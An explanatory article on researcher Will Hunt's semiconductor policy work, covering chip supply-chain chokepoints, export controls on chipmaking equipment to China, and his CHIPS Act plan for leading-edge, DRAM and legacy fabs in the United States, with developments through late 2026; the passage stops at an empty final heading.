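# Will Hunt on chip supply-chain chokepoints and the case for making advanced chips in the United States

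## Who is Will Hunt, and what does he argue?

Will Hunt is a researcher on semiconductor policy. Between 2020 and 2022 he wrote a series of papers on how the United States and its allies make computer chips, where their supply chain is strong, and where a war or an earthquake could break it. He did most of this work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that studies the security implications of new technologies and focused first on AI and computing. He then joined the US Commerce Department office that awards federal subsidies for chip factories. In his papers, he argues that the US government should both keep China from getting the machines and software it would need to make the most advanced chips and pay chipmakers to build advanced factories in the United States.

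### Career and works

Hunt studied political science in graduate school. According to CSET's staff page, he attended Deep Springs College, earned a BA at Yale and an MA at the University of California, Berkeley, and worked on policy at Oxford and at the AI Security Initiative, part of Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. The Berkeley center published his *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), which looks to the aviation industry for lessons about AI safety under competitive pressure.

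Hunt's first work on chips, *The Chipmakers* (Hunt and Zwetsloot, 2020), studied the workforce at the high end of the American industry and found that about 40 percent of it was born abroad. Since 1990, the number of American-born students in the relevant graduate programs had stayed flat, while the number of foreign-born students had more than doubled. In 2021 Hunt proposed a special visa, capped at perhaps 1,000 a year, for experienced chip workers from Taiwan and South Korea. CSET later estimated that new American factories might need 3,500 highly skilled foreign-born workers.

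In 2021 he turned to chipmaking equipment and factories. With Saif Khan and Dahlia Peterson he wrote CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, published that March. On July 20 he testified before a subcommittee of the House Intelligence Committee. His prepared statement, Hunt's *Testimony before the Strategic Technologies and Advanced Research (STAR) Subcommittee* (2021), is the shortest complete version of his views. He wrote *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) alone, and it sets out how he would divide the chip subsidies. In May 2022 he and the economist Andre Barbe followed with CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints*, on whether American toolmakers were moving production overseas. His other work includes a paper on superconducting electronics and a debate over chip subsidies in the *Wall Street Journal*.

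Hunt next became a special adviser for policy in the Commerce Department's CHIPS Office. CSET for a time described him as on leave for the job, and its staff page now lists it in the past tense. By January 2025 the department had awarded $30.7 billion to 19 companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*, but CSET doesn't say which decisions Hunt worked on, so the awards shouldn't be attributed to him. His newest work on the staff page dates from June 2022, so he made his public case before Congress had paid for any of the factories. CSET doesn't say when he left the government or what he did afterwards, and it still describes his Berkeley doctorate as under way.

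### How an AI chip gets made

That case depends on who does what in chipmaking. Hunt's example, the Nvidia processors in the US Department of Energy's supercomputers, shows most of this division of labor.

Nvidia is a fabless firm, meaning it designs chips but has no factory to make them. Its engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out a circuit with billions of tiny switches, or transistors, and check that it will work. Designers also commonly license ready-made blocks of circuitry, which Hunt calls "core IP", from other companies instead of designing every part themselves.

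The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the foundry for these processors. It builds the circuits on thin disks of silicon, called wafers, in a factory called a fab. An advanced chip takes hundreds of process steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Each machine adds material to the wafer, removes some, or checks the result, until the wires and transistors are in place.

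These machines are semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME). The most complex and expensive of them do photolithography, which is printing with light. The fab coats the wafer in a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, then projects a pattern onto it from a plate called a photomask. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and CSET notes that only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, sells a machine that can print with it. Without an EUV machine, a fab would struggle to make the newest processors. The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafers per month (WPM), counting the wafers that enter the process, though fewer come out usable.

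Assembly, testing and packaging come last. Workers and machines cut the wafer into separate chips, test them, and mount each one in a casing that connects it to the rest of the computer. Specialized contractors do much of this work. Hunt told the subcommittee that Taiwan dominated this stage as well, and in 2022 he asked Congress to ensure that American chipmakers had access to advanced packaging at home. If a new fab in the United States had to send its wafers to Taiwan for packaging, its chip production would still partly depend on Taiwan.

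Some companies, called integrated device manufacturers, do everything from design to packaging themselves. Intel is the prominent American example. The difference between Intel and TSMC matters to Hunt's argument because, when he wrote, Intel's advanced fabs in the United States made only Intel's chips. Nvidia and other fabless firms could not have used them to replace lost supply from Taiwan.

### Leading-edge logic, legacy logic and DRAM

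Nvidia's processors are logic chips, which process data rather than store it as memory chips do. Hunt sorts logic chips by node, a generation of manufacturing technology that the industry names in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Node names are not closely comparable between companies, so Hunt treats Intel's 10 nm node as equivalent to the 7 nm nodes of TSMC and Samsung.

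Leading-edge logic means processors made at the newest commercial node, which was 5 nm in January 2022. Six months earlier, Hunt had used a broader definition, telling Congress that the most advanced chips were those below 10 nm. The United States had no capacity at 5 nm, but Hunt says in an endnote that the American figure "increases greatly" if Intel's best chips, which were roughly a generation behind, are also counted.

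In his 2022 report, Hunt defines legacy logic as anything above 16 nm. Nodes between that threshold and the leading-edge one get neither label. Legacy chips are cheaper and more durable than the newest ones, and they go into cars, military vehicles and weapons that don't need the fastest processors. A manufacturer can redesign a legacy chip for a leading-edge fab in an emergency, but Hunt warns that this is expensive and takes months at least.

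The third category in his plan is DRAM, the working memory of computers, phones and servers. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron supply the entire market, and a buyer can usually replace one company's DRAM with another's. Logic chips are much harder to replace, since a product designed around an Intel processor can't simply use one from TSMC instead. AI systems need both kinds of chip. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) describes advances in memory and fabrication as essential to meeting AI's growing need for data and computing power.

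### The argument in two claims

When Hunt, Khan and Peterson wrote in 2021, China relied entirely on the United States and its allies for advanced commercial chips. These countries could therefore decide who in China got the chips, and could refuse state bodies or companies that they judged a threat to human rights or international security. To end this dependence, China had to make the chips itself, but that required fabs full of advanced equipment, and its own toolmakers had serious weaknesses in almost every category. Hunt therefore argues that by withholding the equipment and software now, these countries keep the power to withhold chips later. Such inputs are chokepoints, meaning that so few suppliers can provide them that whoever controls them can deny them to others.

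The three authors wrote that a country with China's resources and political will could overcome the barrier and catch up. CSET has since found that Chinese toolmakers gained market share between 2019 and 2024, though lithography still holds them back.

Hunt also argues for making advanced chips in the United States. American firms lead in chip design and are strong in equipment and EDA software, but the leading-edge fabs were in East Asia, with roughly 85 percent of 5 nm capacity in Taiwan. A war or severe earthquake there could cut American companies off from chips they had designed. Control over chipmaking tools would not solve this, because those companies would need finished chips right away. Hunt's solution was the CHIPS Act, the chipmaking subsidy program that Congress authorized at the start of 2021 and funded in August 2022. He wanted at least $23 billion of the money to go to leading-edge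 logic.

A reader could support strict export controls and think the subsidies a waste, or the reverse, but Hunt links the two claims through the advantage of incumbency. Established firms have the engineers, patents, revenue and demanding customers that a newcomer lacks, and each generation of technology makes catching up more expensive. This advantage helps the allies against China in equipment, but Hunt feared it had begun to help Taiwan and South Korea against the United States in leading-edge fabs. His 2022 report ends by warning that America could find itself in China's position, dependent on two foreign suppliers and unable to afford to catch up.

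The two policies also affect each other. Hunt thought it unlikely that China would invade Taiwan to seize its fabs, partly because the allies could immediately stop sending the tools and materials that keep those fabs running. He and Barbe expected new American fabs to draw toolmakers back to the United States, since those firms like to be near their customers. They also thought the policies could conflict, because American toolmakers might move production abroad to escape the rules if Washington restricted equipment sales without its allies.

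CSET's June 2022 primer, *Sustaining and Growing the U.S. Semiconductor Advantage*, sets out two "primary objectives" for the United States in its introduction: preventing China from producing leading-edge chips and bringing chipmaking capacity back to the country. This is the neatest statement of Hunt's position, and the primer appears on his staff page. But CSET's newsletter credits it to both Owen Daniels and Hunt, who describe the primer as a digest of findings from across the think tank. The wording therefore can't safely be attributed to Hunt alone, but the position can, because he had already called for both subsidies and controls in his testimony the previous summer.

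When Hunt describes in that testimony which country is strong in what, he almost always cites the same source, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a CSET study by his frequent co-author Khan (2021). Agreement between CSET papers on these points is therefore weaker confirmation than it might seem.

### Why the most advanced chips

Hunt wants subsidies to go first to leading-edge chips because they power AI systems and supercomputers. Daniels and Hunt warn that if China has free access to these chips, it could develop AI and other computing capabilities that threaten the United States and its allies. Hunt also argues that the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies need leading-edge logic and memory chips to keep fielding the most advanced computing. He told the House subcommittee that intelligence agencies use energy-hungry high-performance computers for encryption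 and other tasks. He also said that specialized AI chips lacked some of the security features of general-purpose chips, and he wanted the government to fund research to close that gap.

The government can't easily meet these needs with a dedicated chip supply. The Pentagon has tried something close to that since 2004 with the Trusted Foundry Program, which pays US-based companies for guaranteed access to secure chips. According to Hunt, the government buys too few chips to give those companies much reason to keep up with TSMC, so they fell behind and the military ended up with outdated parts. Agencies that want the best chips have to buy from the same fabs as everyone else, which Hunt illustrates with the Energy Department's dependence on Nvidia chips from Taiwan. The location of commercial fabs therefore becomes a security question.

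Hunt also used 2019 sales data from the research firm Gartner to estimate how much of the market is sensitive in this way. He found that $34.4 billion of $137.1 billion in logic sales, or 25 percent, went to uses such as AI, data centers, the military and cars. The estimate is weak. The data cover worldwide sales, but his executive summary presents the 25 percent as a share of American consumption. The data also don't separate leading-edge from legacy chips, and Hunt concedes that his "sensitive" category includes servers that host games. By his own account, most of the leading-edge chips that Americans used at the time went into consumer electronics and related products. Much of the capacity he wanted would therefore have served phones and laptops.

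### What "onshore" means

Hunt uses "onshore" throughout to describe fabs located in the United States, whoever owns them. That includes a TSMC fab in Arizona but not a Micron fab in Taiwan, even though Micron is an American company. His plan for leading-edge logic would have supported one new Intel fab and three foreign-owned ones, two for TSMC and one for Samsung.

A chipmaker's ownership was a poor guide to where its fabs were. In 2021 Intel had 61 percent of its capacity outside the United States, and Micron had 79 percent. Hunt looked at the working fabs that these two firms and a third American chipmaker, Analog Devices, had built themselves. All the fabs built before 2000 were in the United States, but only about 15 percent of the capacity built since 2015 was. He measures demand by location too, so an iPhone that Apple sells in China does not count as American consumption.

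This fits the danger he has in mind, since an earthquake or a blockade would stop a fab no matter who owns it. He does consider nationality when he suggests Micron for the single large DRAM fab in his plan, because an American company "may be more likely" than its South Korean rivals to keep investing in the United States. The figures for Micron's own fabs give little support for that hope.

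## Where are the chokepoints, and how could they be lost?

In his July 2021 testimony, Hunt said the United States and its allies had complementary strengths in the chip industry. American firms were strong in chip design, EDA software, core IP and most equipment, but weak in photolithography and in the most advanced foundries. Dutch and Japanese firms led in photolithography, and South Korean and Taiwanese firms led in advanced manufacturing. China was strongest in packaging, packaging tools and raw materials, and relied heavily on the United States and its allies for fab equipment, EDA, core IP and certain materials.

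The map comes from Khan's January 2021 study with Alexander Mann and Dahlia Peterson. Their estimates of market share, mostly for 2019, put numbers on it:

| Segment | Share of industry's value | US | Japan | Europe | South Korea | Taiwan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 29.8% | 47% | 10% | 10% | 19% | 6% | 5% |
| EDA software | 1.5% | 96% | 3% | 0% | <1% | 0% | <1% |
| Core IP | 0.9% | 52% | 0% | 43% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
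| Fab equipment | 14.9% | 44% | 29% | 23% | 2% | <1% | 1% |
| Fabs | 38.4% | 33% | 10% | 8% | 22% | 19% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | 28% | 7% | 5% | 13% | 29% | 14% |

These figures are based on where companies are headquartered, unlike Hunt's "onshore" measure. They also combine all generations of chips, so Taiwan's 19 percent share of the fab segment does not show its dominance in the newest logic chips.

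Khan and his co-authors also rated China's abilities in dozens of categories. They call a category a chokepoint if advanced chips require it, only the United States and its allies produce it, and China's own capability is low or worse. Their chokepoints include EUV machines, argon fluoride immersion machines (the next most advanced kind), inspection tools, the most precise etching and deposition tools, photoresists, EDA and core IP. They rated China higher in ordinary etching and cleaning, and in chemical mechanical planarization (CMP), which polishes the wafer flat between layers.

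Hunt asked Congress to work with allies to control exports of advanced equipment, especially the two kinds of lithography machine, as well as photomasks, photoresists and some software. Officials would reject license applications by default. These proposals come from *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a CSET policy brief by Khan.

### Design software

Hunt writes very little about EDA. He names it among the inputs that China lacks, but he wants to control software "necessary for China to build and use advanced chip factories", which need not include design software. The case for treating EDA as a chokepoint comes from Khan. EDA accounts for a tiny part of the industry's value, but only American firms sold the full set of tools needed to design a leading-edge chip.

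The American EDA firms' advantage depends partly on the chipmakers. Each manufacturing process limits how chips can be designed, so EDA firms need its details early. TSMC, Samsung and Intel share those details first with the top American firms, such as Synopsys and Cadence, while Chinese firms may get them later and only in part. China's EDA industry had about 300 engineers, while Synopsys alone had more than 5,000. Khan and his co-authors saw ways around the barrier. Chinese start-ups had hired executives and engineers from the American leaders, and a US defense research agency was funding open-source design tools that anyone could use.

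The US government used this chokepoint briefly in 2025. In late May the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licenses to sell EDA software to China, and in early July it dropped the requirement during trade negotiations. The six-week restriction probably alarmed Chinese chip designers without setting them back much.

### Five ways for China to catch up in equipment

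In their March 2021 study for CSET, Hunt, Khan and Peterson identified five things that could help Chinese toolmakers catch up and proposed policies to limit them.

One way a chokepoint could be lost is through access to components. Toolmakers buy many complex parts from specialist suppliers and assemble them, so a Chinese firm that can import the parts avoids years of expensive work. The three authors wanted export controls on these parts as well as on finished machines, such as the light sources, laser amplifiers and optics in EUV machines and the light sources in immersion machines.

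They expected China to spend billions of dollars on subsidies over five years, probably more than such a young industry could use efficiently. They proposed studying the subsidies, publicizing them, and challenging any that broke World Trade Organization rules. They also suggested that the allies could relax export controls if China cut its subsidies, which would be an odd trade for anyone who thinks the controls keep China dependent.

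Chinese firms can also copy knowledge in documents or machines, by stealing designs or taking equipment apart. The authors proposed countering this with tighter controls on technical data and advanced machines, especially models that China had not yet obtained. They also wanted allied governments to screen Chinese investments in toolmakers, since buying a company is another way to get its knowledge.

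Much of what an engineer knows isn't written down. About 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for equipment firms outside China. Few went home, but those who did often got top jobs. The United States treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export, even inside the country. The authors recommended more exemptions and faster licenses so that these engineers would stay.

The fifth is collaboration between toolmakers and fabs. A new machine needs years of testing on a working production line before it is fast and reliable enough to sell widely. Chinese toolmakers had struggled to find fabs willing to help. The authors hoped to preserve the incumbents' advantage by funding research and training in the allied countries, and to weaken China's chip industry by slowing its advanced fabs.

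The proposals conflict because controls that stop Chinese engineers from copying foreign equipment may also give Chinese toolmakers the customers they lacked. A Chinese fab that can buy a proven American machine has little reason to spend years helping a Chinese supplier fix a worse one, but it needs that supplier to succeed if Washington blocks the American machine.

### Could American toolmakers leave?

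In their 2022 CSET brief *Preserving the Chokepoints*, Hunt and Barbe examined whether unilateral controls would drive American toolmakers abroad. Toolmakers might move because American export controls usually don't stop an American company from shipping equipment to China from a factory in another country. The government can close this gap with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Hunt and Barbe accepted that this works for a while, but warned that it encourages companies to remove American technology from their products.

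To see whether firms were already moving abroad, they looked at the annual reports of Applied Materials and KLA, the largest and third-largest American toolmakers. Between 2005 and 2020, the overseas share of their major floor space rose from 13 to 40 percent at Applied Materials and from zero to 67 percent at KLA. Applied Materials made about half of its equipment in Singapore. Lam Research, the second-largest, doesn't report floor space, but its new plant in Malaysia was its biggest.

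Trade data were less alarming. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands still accounted for most of the world's equipment exports, and the share from countries such as Singapore stayed constant from the mid-2010s to 2020. The United States and Japan were tied as the largest exporters. Hunt and Barbe note that a new factory may take years to affect exports, so the export and square footage data don't necessarily contradict each other. Square footage is also a rough guide to production, because factories of the same size can produce different amounts of equipment.

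The brief has less evidence that export controls were the cause. Hunt and Barbe read public statements, which they admit are self-serving, from the four largest American toolmakers and found other reasons for building abroad: skilled workers, nearby customers, foreign subsidies and the purchase of foreign companies. KLA's founder, for instance, chose Israel for its engineers, though other places offered better tax incentives. No firm blamed trade tensions. But the three largest had told investors that they could use their overseas factories to keep supplying Chinese chipmakers on the US government's restricted list. This shows they were able and willing to move production in response to controls, but Hunt and Barbe say it was too early to tell whether they would.

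They mainly recommended that the United States act with its allies. The existing forum for coordinating such controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had 42 members, including Russia, and was slow to act and sometimes unable to. They wanted a smaller group with Japan, the Netherlands and a few others. They also asked Congress to fund the CHIPS Act, consider tax credits for toolmakers, and exempt foreigners with doctorates in certain technical fields from green card limits.

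Five months later the Biden administration greatly expanded its controls on equipment for China. According to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the government then worked with Japan and the Netherlands to overhaul their rules, though these never fully matched the American ones. Hunt and Barbe got much of the cooperation they wanted, but only after the United States had acted alone, which they had advised against.

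### What Chinese toolmakers have gained

CSET published market data in 2025 that allow a partial test of the 2021 map. Between 2019 and 2024, Chinese firms gained about eight percentage points of the world market in both dry etching tools and CMP tools. Their share of deposition tools, which add thin layers of material to the wafer, rose from 2 to 7 percent. Chinese firms started with very small shares, and American firms still held around 60 percent of all three markets in 2024.

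The lithography market hardly changed. Dutch firms had 79 percent of it and Japanese firms 17 percent. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the main Chinese producer, had only 4 percent of the market even for an older type of machine used to make legacy chips. China also had less than 1 percent of the market for atomic layer deposition, the most precise way to add a layer to a chip.

China's progress roughly fits Khan's map. It advanced most in polishing and etching, where it already had moderate ability, and least in the hardest categories. Testing equipment is a partial exception. Khan and his co-authors found no Chinese sales of tools for testing complex processors in their 2019 data, and called advanced testing a notable chokepoint. Chinese firms entered that market in 2020 and had 5 percent of it by 2024.

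CSET's figures rely on self-reported revenue and leave out tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own use. This omission could matter a good deal for Huawei, which has its own equipment subsidiaries. Market share also lags behind technical progress, since a firm has to develop a machine before it can sell many.

Chinese toolmakers look stronger in their home market. CSIS estimates that they supplied 9.6 percent of the equipment bought in China in 2023, though the research firm Bernstein put the figure nearer 15 percent. Their share was 21 percent by the second quarter of 2025, according to a Huatai Securities estimate in Caixin Global's *US House panel urges tighter curbs on chip equipment exports to China* (2025). The size of the rise is uncertain because these estimates may not be comparable. According to Yole Group's *Market and Technology Trends*, Chinese suppliers in 2025 had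 over 30 percent of the home market in deposition, etching and polishing, about 12 percent in inspection, and less than 5 percent in lithography, where they mainly served packaging plants.

The chokepoints are eroding unevenly. Those eroding fastest include etching, deposition and polishing, where American firms lead. Lithography has held up best, but a Dutch company has most of that market.

### Did the controls cause this?

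Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argue in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024) that American policy is partly to blame. In their view, broad unilateral controls convinced Chinese chipmakers that American suppliers were unreliable, so they "designed out" American tools and replaced them with tools from China or third countries. American firms lose revenue in the world's largest equipment market, which leaves them less money for research. Applied Materials and another American toolmaker, Onto Innovation, paid for the report, and both have an obvious interest in looser controls. Still, its recommendations for fewer unilateral controls and more effort to bring in allies are close to Hunt and Barbe's.

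CSIS, which published this report, also published the best reply to it, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. The reply points out that China was trying to replace foreign equipment long before the controls. A Chinese government plan from 2006 called for self-sufficiency in chips. A 2015 roadmap set deadlines for particular machines, including immersion lithography by 2025 and EUV by 2030. China also came to dominate the equipment for making solar cells, although the United States never restricted it.

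The financial data are also mixed. Research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. In every year from 2016 to 2024, the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere. CSIS thinks the most likely explanation is that Chinese fabs were stockpiling machines before the next round of restrictions. If so, the American firms' losses may only have been postponed, and Reinsch and colleagues could still be right about revenue.

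CSIS concedes that controls made China want its own equipment more. In 2019, the memory chipmaker YMTC put more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to work on removing American technology because it feared US controls were coming, though no significant ones applied to it yet. That is good evidence for Reinsch and colleagues' account of motives. But wanting to build the equipment doesn't mean China can, and since 2022 the controls have also denied Chinese toolmakers American parts and expertise.

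Hunt, Khan and Peterson assumed from the start that China wanted independence, so the early Chinese plans don't weaken their case. Their case depends on the controls slowing Chinese engineers more than they motivate Chinese buyers. IAPS judges that equipment controls have significantly set back China's production of AI chips. The balance is harder to measure for the toolmakers, because lithography is both the most tightly controlled kind of equipment and the hardest to make, so China might have made little progress there even without the controls.

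### Lithography in late 2026

China has begun to make immersion lithography machines. These put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns, and a fab can use them to make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer of the chip repeatedly. The state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna leads the work, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The company plans to build about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. Reuters' unnamed source said the machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's.

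This is later than the 2015 roadmap required but earlier than some outsiders expected. Only a month earlier, the AI Futures Project had forecast that China would reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Five machines aren't enough to refute that forecast. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), and a fab needs a machine that stays accurate over thousands of wafers. A Chinese machine would also need foreign chemicals, because Chinese suppliers have under 1 percent of the market for the photoresist used in immersion lithography, according to James's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026). Photoresists were among the materials that Hunt wanted to control.

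China is further from producing EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype machine, still years from production. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype EUV light source and said that 90 percent of its parts were Chinese. Its output is only 15 watts (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). The company promises a commercial product in three to five years, but experts doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Still, in 2021 Hunt and his co-authors wanted to withhold components including the light source, which Chinese firms are now trying to make themselves.

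Meanwhile, the allies are arguing over how tightly to restrict sales of immersion machines to China. China can't buy ASML's EUV machines, and Dutch rules block some of ASML's immersion models, but Chinese fabs still buy many older ones. China accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of immersion machines to China and the servicing of those already there. It would give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

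The Dutch government objects that export controls are its own decision. On November 30, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed it at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

Hunt told Congress in 2021 that the allies should deny China immersion machines, so the bill shares one of his main targets, but its method is closer to what he and Barbe warned about a year later. A servicing ban would probably hurt Chinese fabs most if it came soon, while they have almost no domestic machines to fall back on. But if Washington imposes it over Dutch objections, ASML and its European suppliers will have a strong reason to build their machines without American technology.

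## Why does Hunt want advanced fabs on US soil, and how many?

In his January 2022 report, Hunt examined which kinds of chipmaking the United States most needed to have on its own soil, and how much of each. He expected Congress to give the Commerce Department $37 billion for new fabs, not counting $2 billion reserved for older technology. He recommended using the $37 billion for four leading-edge logic fabs, one large DRAM fab, and as many legacy logic fabs as the remaining money would support.

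| Type of chip | Main locations of capacity, 2021 | US share | Proposed new fabs | Cost to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic (5 nm) | 85% Taiwan, 15% South Korea | None | 4 | $23 billion |
| DRAM | 49% South Korea, 42% China and Taiwan | 1.4% | 1 | $5–10 billion |
| Legacy logic (above 16 nm) | 63% China and Taiwan | 8% | 2–5 | $4–9 billion |

He proposed nothing for flash memory, sensors and most other chips, because more countries make them and buyers can usually find substitutes.

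### Is Taiwan's share really 85 percent?

The 85 percent figure doesn't match the data in Hunt's own appendix. There, a table drawn from an industry database of fabs gives Taiwan 360,000 of the world's 538,875 WPM at 4–5 nm, or 67 percent. South Korea has 31 percent, and a research group that doesn't sell chips has the rest. (The table converts everything to small 200 mm wafers. Leading-edge fabs use 300 mm wafers, so the real world total was about 240,000 a month.)

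Hunt labels the 85 percent figure "foundry", so he may have counted only the capacity available to outside customers, leaving out what Samsung kept for its own chips. This would explain the whole gap only if Samsung kept more than 60 percent of its 5 nm capacity for itself. Including the 7 nm generation doesn't fully explain the gap either, since it raises Taiwan's share only to 81 percent, even without Intel's fabs. The DRAM and legacy figures roughly match the appendix.

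The lower figure, 67 percent, is the safer one for Taiwan's share of all 5 nm capacity in 2021. Using it wouldn't change Hunt's argument much, because the United States had no 5 nm capacity and a company that designs a chip for TSMC can't quickly move it to Samsung.

### What could stop production?

Hunt thinks an invasion of Taiwan could permanently end trade with both China and Taiwan. He doubts that China would invade for the fabs, which the fighting could damage, but China wants Taiwan for other reasons. He writes that an invasion had become more likely in recent years but doesn't say how likely, which makes it hard to judge the subsidies as insurance. Spending $23 billion may make sense if the chance of war within a decade is one in five but not if it is one in a thousand.

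Taiwan also lies on a fault line and is about the size of Maryland, so a single disaster could threaten all its fabs. In September 1999, an earthquake cut power to the Hsinchu Science Park, the center of the island's chip industry, and closed it for six days. Memory chip prices tripled. In 2021, during a global chip shortage, a drought forced the government to take emergency measures to secure water for TSMC. But the 1999 closure was short compared with the two to four years that Hunt allows for bringing a new fab to full capacity, so the case for spending $23 billion rests mostly on the risk of war.

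Hunt considers South Korea safer. It has few earthquakes, and he calls the risk from North Korea low but not negligible. But South Korea's memory fabs are close together, with about half of its DRAM capacity in one city, Hwaseong. China's fabs are spread across many cities, so a natural disaster is unlikely to stop them all.

### The $23 billion calculation

Hunt wanted enough leading-edge capacity to meet all American demand through about 2027. He calculated the cost separately for two generations of chips:

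| | 3 nm (2023) | 2 nm (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| World demand for new capacity | 276,000 WPM | 303,000 WPM |
| American demand (one quarter) | 69,000 WPM | 76,000 WPM |
| Fabs needed, at 35,000 WPM each | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Cost of building each fab | $24 billion | $32 billion |
| Subsidy for each fab | $5 billion | $6 billion |
| Total subsidy | $10 billion | $13 billion |

The two totals add up to $23 billion, or 62 percent of the money available. The government would pay about a fifth of each fab's cost, and the chipmaker would pay the rest.

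The estimate of world demand is the least reliable part of the calculation. Hunt started from an estimate that TSMC had added 250,000 WPM of leading-edge capacity in four years. He assumed that TSMC made half of the world's leading-edge chips, so the world needed 500,000 WPM of new capacity every four years, or 250,000 every two. He then added 5 percent a year for growth, roughly the growth rate of the chip industry as a whole.

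Hunt's assumption that TSMC makes half of leading-edge chips is odd, because his report puts 85 percent of the capacity in Taiwan. The assumption makes sense if Intel's best chips count as leading-edge, but Hunt excludes them when he says that the United States has no leading-edge capacity. If TSMC's share were 85 percent, the same method would give American demand of about 41,000 WPM in 2023, little more than one fab's capacity. Still, his starting figure of 250,000 WPM is close to the 240,000 WPM of 5 nm capacity in his appendix, so it may be about right despite the inconsistent reasoning.

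The one-quarter share is also a guess. An industry study found that the United States consumed a quarter of all chips by value, and Hunt applied that figure to leading-edge logic for lack of better data. He admits that it could be too high, because Americans probably buy more expensive chips than average, so their share of spending overstates their share of wafers. It could also be too low, because they probably buy a larger share of leading-edge chips than of chips overall.

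Even if all these assumptions are right, the money doesn't last long. Hunt estimated that meeting American demand for the following generation, due in 2028, could take more than $21 billion in additional subsidies. Congress could instead spread the original money over ten years, but that would cover only about a third of demand.

### One fab for Intel, one for Samsung and two for TSMC

A company can't easily replace a TSMC chip with one from Intel or Samsung, so Hunt wanted to divide the logic fabs according to whose chips Americans use. He counted 265 million devices sold in the United States each year and assigned 55 percent to TSMC, 25 percent to Intel and 20 percent to Samsung. With four fabs, TSMC would get two, and Intel and Samsung would get one each.

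Hunt's count is crude. He treats each device as one chip, so a server counts the same as a phone, although server chips are usually much larger and use more of a wafer. Servers make up only 3 million of his 265 million devices. He also counts only each device's main processor, which leaves out Nvidia's AI processors, a serious omission in a plan he justifies partly by the needs of AI. Correcting these errors would give data centers more weight, which could help both Intel, then the main supplier of server processors, and TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips.

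The four fabs cover two generations, with about two at 3 nm and two at 2 nm, so in each generation at least one of the three companies would have no new American fab. If their chips aren't interchangeable, the plan can't meet all the demand for each company's chips in both generations.

Hunt's reasoning for the rest of the money is looser. A DRAM fab is rarely worth building below 100,000 wafers per month, so he proposed one of that size, equal to about 6 percent of world capacity. In an emergency, it would supply only the most sensitive uses. He based its subsidy on the cost of a flash memory fab, then raised the estimate because DRAM needs more sophisticated equipment. Legacy fabs are cheaper. One at 22 nm would need about $1.7 billion in subsidies. He hoped that Germany, Japan and other allies would build more of these so that the United States could concentrate on the leading edge.

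### Should the fabs have American owners?

Three of the four logic fabs would belong to foreign companies. Intel has argued that the United States relies too much on foreign investment, which leaves the country dependent on others' intellectual property for its economic competitiveness and national security. Intel gains if the government agrees. But a foreign owner does decide where to develop its next generation of technology. A TSMC fab in Arizona might also struggle in a long war if it lost contact with the company's engineers in Taiwan.

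Hunt considered giving Intel two fabs and TSMC only one, but rejected this because the United States would still depend on Taiwan for half of the TSMC chips it uses. Intel was also a risky choice for a national champion because it couldn't yet match TSMC's 5 nm chips and its delays had held up an Energy Department supercomputer. Hunt's reasoning is strong for a sudden loss of supply, when Apple and Nvidia would need a working TSMC production line, but weaker for the longer term. Washington has since taken a stake in Intel.

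Hunt thinks the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry Program, an alternative to relying on commercial fabs, had problems beyond the government's small orders. Companies had to get security clearances for employees who worked on sensitive products, and in 2007 the program expanded to cover chip design, assembly and packaging. But a chip passes through so many suppliers that the Pentagon couldn't verify them all, and a cleared employee could still sabotage a chip. The Pentagon had begun moving to a "zero-trust" approach, which treats every chip as unsafe until it passes extensive tests. This made it easier to buy from commercial fabs, including foreign-owned ones.

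### What AI demand does to the estimate

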